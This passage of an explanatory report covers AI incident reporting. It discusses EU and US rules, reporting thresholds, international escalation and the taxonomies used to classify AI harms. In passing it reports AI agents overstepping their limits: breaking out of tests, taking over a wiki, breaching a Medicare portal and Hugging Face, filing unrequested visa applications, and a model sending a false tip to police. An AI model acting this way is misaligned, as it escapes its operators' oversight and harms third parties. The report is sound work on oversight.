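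The AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Formal cases could follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

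OpenAI's other decisions suggest that the definition gives companies little guidance. The company filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, could not fit that event under any of the four harms. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, however, OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems".

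### Federal steps in the United States

Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force nevertheless said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for this. The following day the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

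Hoefer describes the practices' central term, the "super intelligence control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and thereby compromises the limits or oversight its operator has set. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. It does not count if an outsider's manipulation was the main cause, as when someone hides instructions in a web page the agent reads. The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

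Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, and the Hugging Face breach appears to be one too. A company can apply this test using its own logs, because the test concerns what the agent did, not what happened to anyone afterwards. People can still disagree about what "significant" means, and companies are free to ignore the practices.

### How high the threshold should be

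Companies want to know in advance which events they must report. Much of the EU's definition is vague or relies on undefined terms, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that this makes reporting procedures hard to build. California's numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk are much easier to apply, but they exclude many incidents. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users, which would fall far below the thresholds.

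Regulators' workload is another reason for a high threshold. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* notes that, by one account, frontier laboratories' products have been involved in tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour. No regulator could investigate that many individually. But the number also suggests that the present thresholds leave out many incidents.

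A candid report may also expose a company to liability, because it sets out what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer says this information could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. The EU's code of practice states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but it would not by itself stop a claimant from using the facts in the report.

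Advocates of a lower threshold want to learn from failures before they hurt anyone. Gomez and colleagues also argue that a developer may discover that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon, or that someone has stolen its weights, but cannot see what happens next. The people who later see the harm may not know that an AI model contributed. A law that requires a report only after death or injury therefore makes the duty depend on something the developer often cannot know. This seems a decisive objection to requiring injury in SB 53's clause on stolen weights, though it has less force for a medical device whose maker hears about injured patients.

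Voluntary disclosure has also been slow. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. A shorter deadline would help in such a case only if the event were reportable, and would not help when a company fails to notice an event. In July an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic did not detect it until late September. The EU's fixed deadlines would not penalise that delay, because they start when someone becomes aware of an incident.

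In September 2026, GovAI proposed extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. These rules would have covered both of the year's test cases. GovAI also recommended independent investigations of the more serious events, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a trial of "safe harbour" protection for companies that report early and candidly. Companies that have signed the EU's code may face less extra work than this suggests because, as Hennis notes, under the code they are already expected to consider near misses when they reassess risks.

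Matias and Zhang are more concerned with who has to report. The RAISE Act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, and Matias and Zhang argue that these criteria cannot account for agents. They would consider how autonomously a system acts, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. Developers of models that anyone can download often cannot observe incidents, so Matias and Zhang would extend reporting along the whole supply chain.

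### Escalating an incident internationally

An event that meets a national threshold may still need no response from other countries. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for sorting events into those that require international coordination, those that merit an alert and those that need neither. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the event is in scope. Three kinds of event then lead straight to escalation, whether or not anyone has been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. They based this rule on the World Health Organization's requirement that countries report any case of smallpox.

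For other events, the assessor groups incidents with the same root cause and then considers how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether it can be reversed. A near miss that exposes a weakness in other systems or countries leads to an alert.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents, of which five led to escalation, two led to an alert and three were discarded. Grouping affected the severity rating for sexualised images that users of the chatbot Grok made of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. One image might rate as moderate harm, but together they were severe. The exercise is better at exposing gaps than at proving that the criteria work, because it covered only ten incidents and the people who designed the criteria also applied them.

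The Hugging Face breach would probably count as loss of control and go straight to escalation. The visa applications might also count, since the model acted outside the limits of its task, although 20 incomplete forms hardly justify an international response. Governments would need a more exact definition of "loss of control" before they could use the trigger.

Some harms have no single event to escalate. OpenAI estimates that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A continuing harm on that scale would either trigger escalation permanently or escape regulators' notice. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, regulators would first need developers to measure the same harms in the same way and share the results continuously.

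## Classifying the harm and its cause

Incident databases try to record harms consistently by using taxonomies, which are sets of labels with rules for assigning them. AIID has long used two. The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy records what harm an incident caused and who suffered it. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) records what the system was for, what technology it used and why it probably failed. An incident can have labels from both.

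### How CSET's annotators classify harm

CSET's annotators read the reports about an incident and look for four elements:

1. an entity, meaning a person, place or thing, that suffered the harm or risked suffering it;
2. a harm event, in which harm occurred, or a harm issue, in which it could have occurred;
3. a direct link between the harm and the AI's behaviour;
4. an AI system.

An incident that lacks any of these is not an AI harm under CSET's definition, although it stays in the database. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 14 of 16 annotated incidents in law enforcement met the definition, compared with 19 of 35 in arts, entertainment and recreation and 6 of 15 in education.

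For this taxonomy, Hoffmann and Frase define AI as machines that learn and perform tasks that typically require human intelligence. This excludes fixed rules and statistical formulas. For decades, American hospitals estimated kidney function with a formula that included a multiplier for race, which understated the risk to Black patients. The formula contributed directly to this harm, but the annotators would not count it because the formula is not AI. They can answer "maybe" when they cannot tell AI from ordinary automation.

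The annotators assess tangible and intangible harm separately. Tangible harm covers injury, financial loss and physical damage, including to infrastructure or the natural environment. It has no minimum severity, so scraped skin counts. For intangible harm, they look for only three kinds of "special interest": harmful content such as hate speech or misinformation, different treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race, and violations of rights, civil liberties or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these three because they are fairly common in AIID, matter to policymakers and are relatively easy to assess. They left privacy violations and psychological harm for possible later editions.

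An incident can involve both tangible and intangible harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tangible harm included families' debts, and the intangible harm included the algorithm's disproportionate flagging of immigrants as suspicious.

When the harm is tangible, there must be a specific victim whom someone could in principle identify, even if the reports don't name them. When it is intangible, a group that annotators can describe is enough. For example, Google's advertising system showed more advertisements for criminal record checks to people who searched for names common among Black Americans. The looser test suits discrimination and hateful content, which often affect a whole group with no record of the individual victims.

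Annotators also record how independently the system was acting:

- **Level 1:** it acted with no human oversight at the time.
- **Level 2:** it acted by itself while a person watched and could override it.
- **Level 3:** it made a suggestion, and a person decided whether to follow it.

Hoffmann and Frase hope that these levels will help to show what human oversight can and cannot prevent.

Two annotators classify each incident independently. Colleagues then review their work, and a random selection goes through a further quality check before publication.

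Annotators often disagree about intangible harm. In October 2020, the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle livestreamed a match using an AI camera that was supposed to follow the ball but repeatedly followed an official's bald head instead. Hoffmann and Frase note that some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would say that the fans or the official suffered emotional distress and therefore harm.

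The labels published in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 80* do not settle the matter. The database's summary lists the livestream's viewers as harmed, while the CSET annotation gives "no" for special-interest intangible harm. Both can be correct, because emotional distress is not one of the three kinds of harm in that category, so even an annotator who was certain that the official had suffered would have had to answer "no". Narrow categories make agreement easier partly because they leave out the harms that people argue about most.

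CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with these labels in AIID, so some of the annotations may not have been published there.

### How GMF's annotators infer a cause

A newspaper can usually report that someone was hurt, but it seldom knows how the AI system worked. GMF's designers wanted experts to be able to make an informed guess and to mark it as one. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, describe the procedure:

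1. Label the system's goal, such as face recognition, which the reports nearly always make clear.
2. Retrieve earlier incidents in which the system had the same goal, along with their labels.
3. Infer the method or technology from the reports, the earlier incidents and expert knowledge.
4. Search again, this time for incidents that share the method.
5. Infer the technical cause of the failure from everything gathered so far.

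The annotator marks each label "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. For each label, the annotator includes the passage that supports it and, where needed, explains the reasoning, so that an expert can later check the label and upgrade or remove it. When no existing label fits, the annotator creates a new one with a short definition.

Annotators are less certain at each successive stage. They rarely have to guess a goal, so the most common "potential" goals on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page appear in only one incident each. But they marked "convolutional neural network", a technology common in image recognition, as known in 47 incidents and potential in 39.

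In 2023, Pittaras and McGregor reported a pilot in which researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Just over 51% of the labels were marked only as "potential". The average incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. Some incidents had several causes, as when a model is biased and also too opaque for anyone to diagnose the bias. But annotators may also list several possible causes when they cannot tell which one was responsible, and the average does not distinguish between these cases.

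Annotators took 20 to 30 minutes per incident while they were still creating labels, and about three to five minutes when suitable labels existed. At the faster rate, one person could label the 1,460 incidents that AIID held in spring 2026 in roughly 75 to 120 hours.

The second and fourth steps can spread one annotator's mistake to later labels. If an early annotator wrongly guesses that a translation system failed for lack of training data, the next person to label a translation incident will see that guess and may repeat it. Ten incidents with the same "potential" cause are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent diagnoses. The supporting passages and explanations help catch such mistakes only if somebody checks them.

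### One incident with both sets of labels

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, according to a Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*.

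Pittaras and McGregor use this event, AIID's incident 72, to demonstrate GMF. The goal was clearly "translation", and a search for it returned two earlier incidents. In one, Google Translate had paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and in the other, a Chinese app had translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.

One news report said Facebook had recently announced a move to neural networks for translation, which supported the method label "neural network". The second method label was "distributional learning", broadly meaning learning what words mean from the words that appear near them. For the failure, Pittaras and McGregor chose the labels "distributional bias" and "limited training data". They drew on a report that Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate, and on what experts know about languages with little training data.

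The AI Incident Database's published annotation of *Incident 72* includes the comment that the training data "presumably" did not represent the man's dialect adequately. This is a reasonable guess, but Language Log found the description of the mistake puzzling, and the news reports do not establish what was in Facebook's data.

The CSET annotation of the same incident is only partly filled in on the public page. The table completes it by applying CSET's rules.

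| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Was an AI system involved? | Yes, a machine translator | Inference |
| Is there an identifiable victim? | Yes, the man who was arrested | Inference |
| Is there a direct link? | Yes, the police acted on the mistranslation | Inference |
| Was there tangible harm? | Unclear | Published note on the arrest and questioning, with no harm level shown |
| Was there special-interest intangible harm? | Yes | Published label |
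| How autonomous was the system? | Level 1 or level 3 | Inference |

The tangible harm row is the hardest. The arrest fits CSET's general description of tangible harm because anyone could have observed and verified it. But a few hours in custody are not an injury or physical damage, and they are a financial loss only if the man lost pay. Although the detention was physical, it therefore fits better under intangible harm, probably as a violation of his civil liberties.

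The autonomy level depends on whose use of the system the annotator has in mind. Facebook's software translated the post without anyone checking it, which is level 1. The police treated the translation as information and chose to act on it, which is level 3. An analyst studying human oversight would want the level 3 classification, because an officer could have prevented the arrest by asking an Arabic speaker.

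GMF's failure labels cover only technical causes, so none of them fits the police's failure to check the translation. Limited training data may well explain the mistranslation, but not why the police relied on it unchecked. Even if Facebook improved its model, the police could still act on the next error in the same way.

### Agreement, missing facts and upkeep

Taxonomies are useful for counting incidents only if different annotators would choose the same labels. Neither Hoffmann and Frase nor Paeth and colleagues give a figure for how often CSET's annotators agreed. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but could not remove it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experience. Preliminary questions, such as whether the incident involved physical objects or happened in the entertainment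 industry, helped by directing annotators to the essential details.

A working group at AIAAIC, the third public collection of incidents, measured agreement more systematically while developing a taxonomy of nine types of harm and 69 specific harms. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) report in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that members made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. For each incident, the group calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The group used low scores to find definitions that needed rewriting. It expects the average score to rise as the taxonomy improves but never to reach 1. Nobody outside the group had yet tested the taxonomy, so people who did not help write the definitions may agree less.

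When reports lack technical facts, better definitions cannot supply them, and the two taxonomies handle these gaps differently. CSET's instructions, on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, warn annotators that they will probably lack the information to name the AI's methods and tell them to enter "unclear" if so. A GMF annotator can record a guess as "potential". CSET's approach is safer for statistics, while GMF's is more useful to an engineer deciding what to check in a similar system, provided that nobody later counts the guesses as findings.

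GMF also fits some incidents poorly. Paeth and colleagues note that AIID includes many harms that involve no technical failure, such as malicious deepfakes, and suggest that annotators need not apply GMF to them. Incidents that last for years are also hard to classify, because the developer may have changed the model several times and each version may have failed for different reasons.

Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of methods designed before transformers, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. GMF avoids this by letting annotators add labels, but that makes it harder to compare incidents from different years. If annotators create a label in 2024, an incident labelled in 2022 may lack it only because the label did not exist yet.

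Harms change more slowly than technology, since a broken arm is the same harm whatever software caused it. Abercrombie and colleagues expect to add specific harms to their taxonomy more often than new types of harm. Even so, the taxonomy took volunteers hundreds of hours, and the researchers doubt they can sustain the effort.

Money and organisation are probably bigger obstacles to labelling incidents than the time each one takes. Paeth and colleagues counted GMF labels on 188 of more than 750 incidents, although the pilot had suggested that labelling would soon become quick.

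### Labelling with a language model

One response is to automate the work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to read the reports on each AIID incident and rate the harm. Arcola AI built and runs the pipeline. The ratings cover 13 categories of harm, each with five levels of severity from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories are based on CSET's taxonomy. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

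According to MIT, the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other. The article with the details is still forthcoming, and it is hard to judge this result without the figures. If two experts often disagree about severity, a model could match their rate of agreement and still be wrong in many cases. The comparison may also make the model look better than it is, since a single expert would probably agree with a consensus more often than with another expert.

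MIT warns that some ratings will not match the experts' consensus and advises users to treat trends as indicative. The lowest level, "negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so users cannot tell slight harm from none. Because the model rates one incident at a time, the ratings miss harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

Sidhu and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that nobody had applied any of AIID's taxonomies to the full database. Their claim is compatible with the tracker because they were discussing the taxonomies that AIID hosts. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* names CSET's, GMF and two from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sort risks by cause and by subject. The 13-category severity scale is not on that list because MIT publishes it on its own site. That scale covers the full database but depends on a language model,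 and no team of human annotators has covered every incident.

AIID also displays machine-made labels from the two MIT taxonomies on some incident pages. For the mistranslation of "good morning", the labels list the AI as the cause, the outcome as unintentional and the category as "lack of capability or robustness". A human annotator using CSET's first edition had classified the same failure as "specification", meaning that the system did not do what its designers intended, although "robustness" was also an option. Both classifications are defensible, but a researcher counting robustness failures would get different totals from the two schemes.

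### Failures of use

Newer taxonomies can record causes that involve people. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC in which a system that generates text, images, audio or video was at fault. For each incident, they recorded who was harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. Their scheme has 41 harms in 12 categories, and 14 types of failure grouped by whether they arose during the system's design, development, release or use.

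They began with an existing taxonomy of engineering failures but had to add to it because so many incidents came from how people used the technology. Failures of use appeared in 301 of the 499 incidents, compared with 118 for development, 112 for design and nine for release. Malicious use alone accounted for 198. Hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, appeared in 56.

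The largest category of harm was "autonomy", with 178 incidents. Here the word means people's control over their own identity and work, not the machine's independence as in CSET's taxonomy. Most of these incidents were impersonations or violations of intellectual property and similar rights.

Recording the victim, the harm and the failure together reveals patterns that neither CSET's labels nor GMF's would show alone. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake, and failures of use were the most common cause. When users were harmed, hallucinations were more often the cause. Testing a model for accuracy would therefore do more to protect its users than the people others target with it.

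The scheme also allows for shared responsibility. When lawyers submitted false information from a chatbot to a court, Li and colleagues recorded both hallucination and "improper use", because the lawyers should have checked the information. The arrest over "good morning" similarly involved a faulty translation and police officers who did not verify it.

Li and colleagues' numbers depend on some generous assumptions. Two researchers trained together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, so the final codes don't show how often they first disagreed. If a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst. For example, one user had a dog put down after a chatbot recommended it, and they coded the case as if the decision had been wrong and the user had suffered significant harm. Abercrombie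 and colleagues, by contrast, would call a harm "actual" only if the sources explicitly state that it happened.

Press coverage may also partly explain why malicious use is so prominent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that deepfakes attract coverage, while companies have little reason to publicise problems in design and testing. A reporter can often establish that a fraudster used a cloned voice, but not whether the developer had a safeguard that should have prevented it. Their count of 13 incidents caused by failed safeguards is therefore probably too low, and some of the 198 cases of malicious use may also belong in that group.
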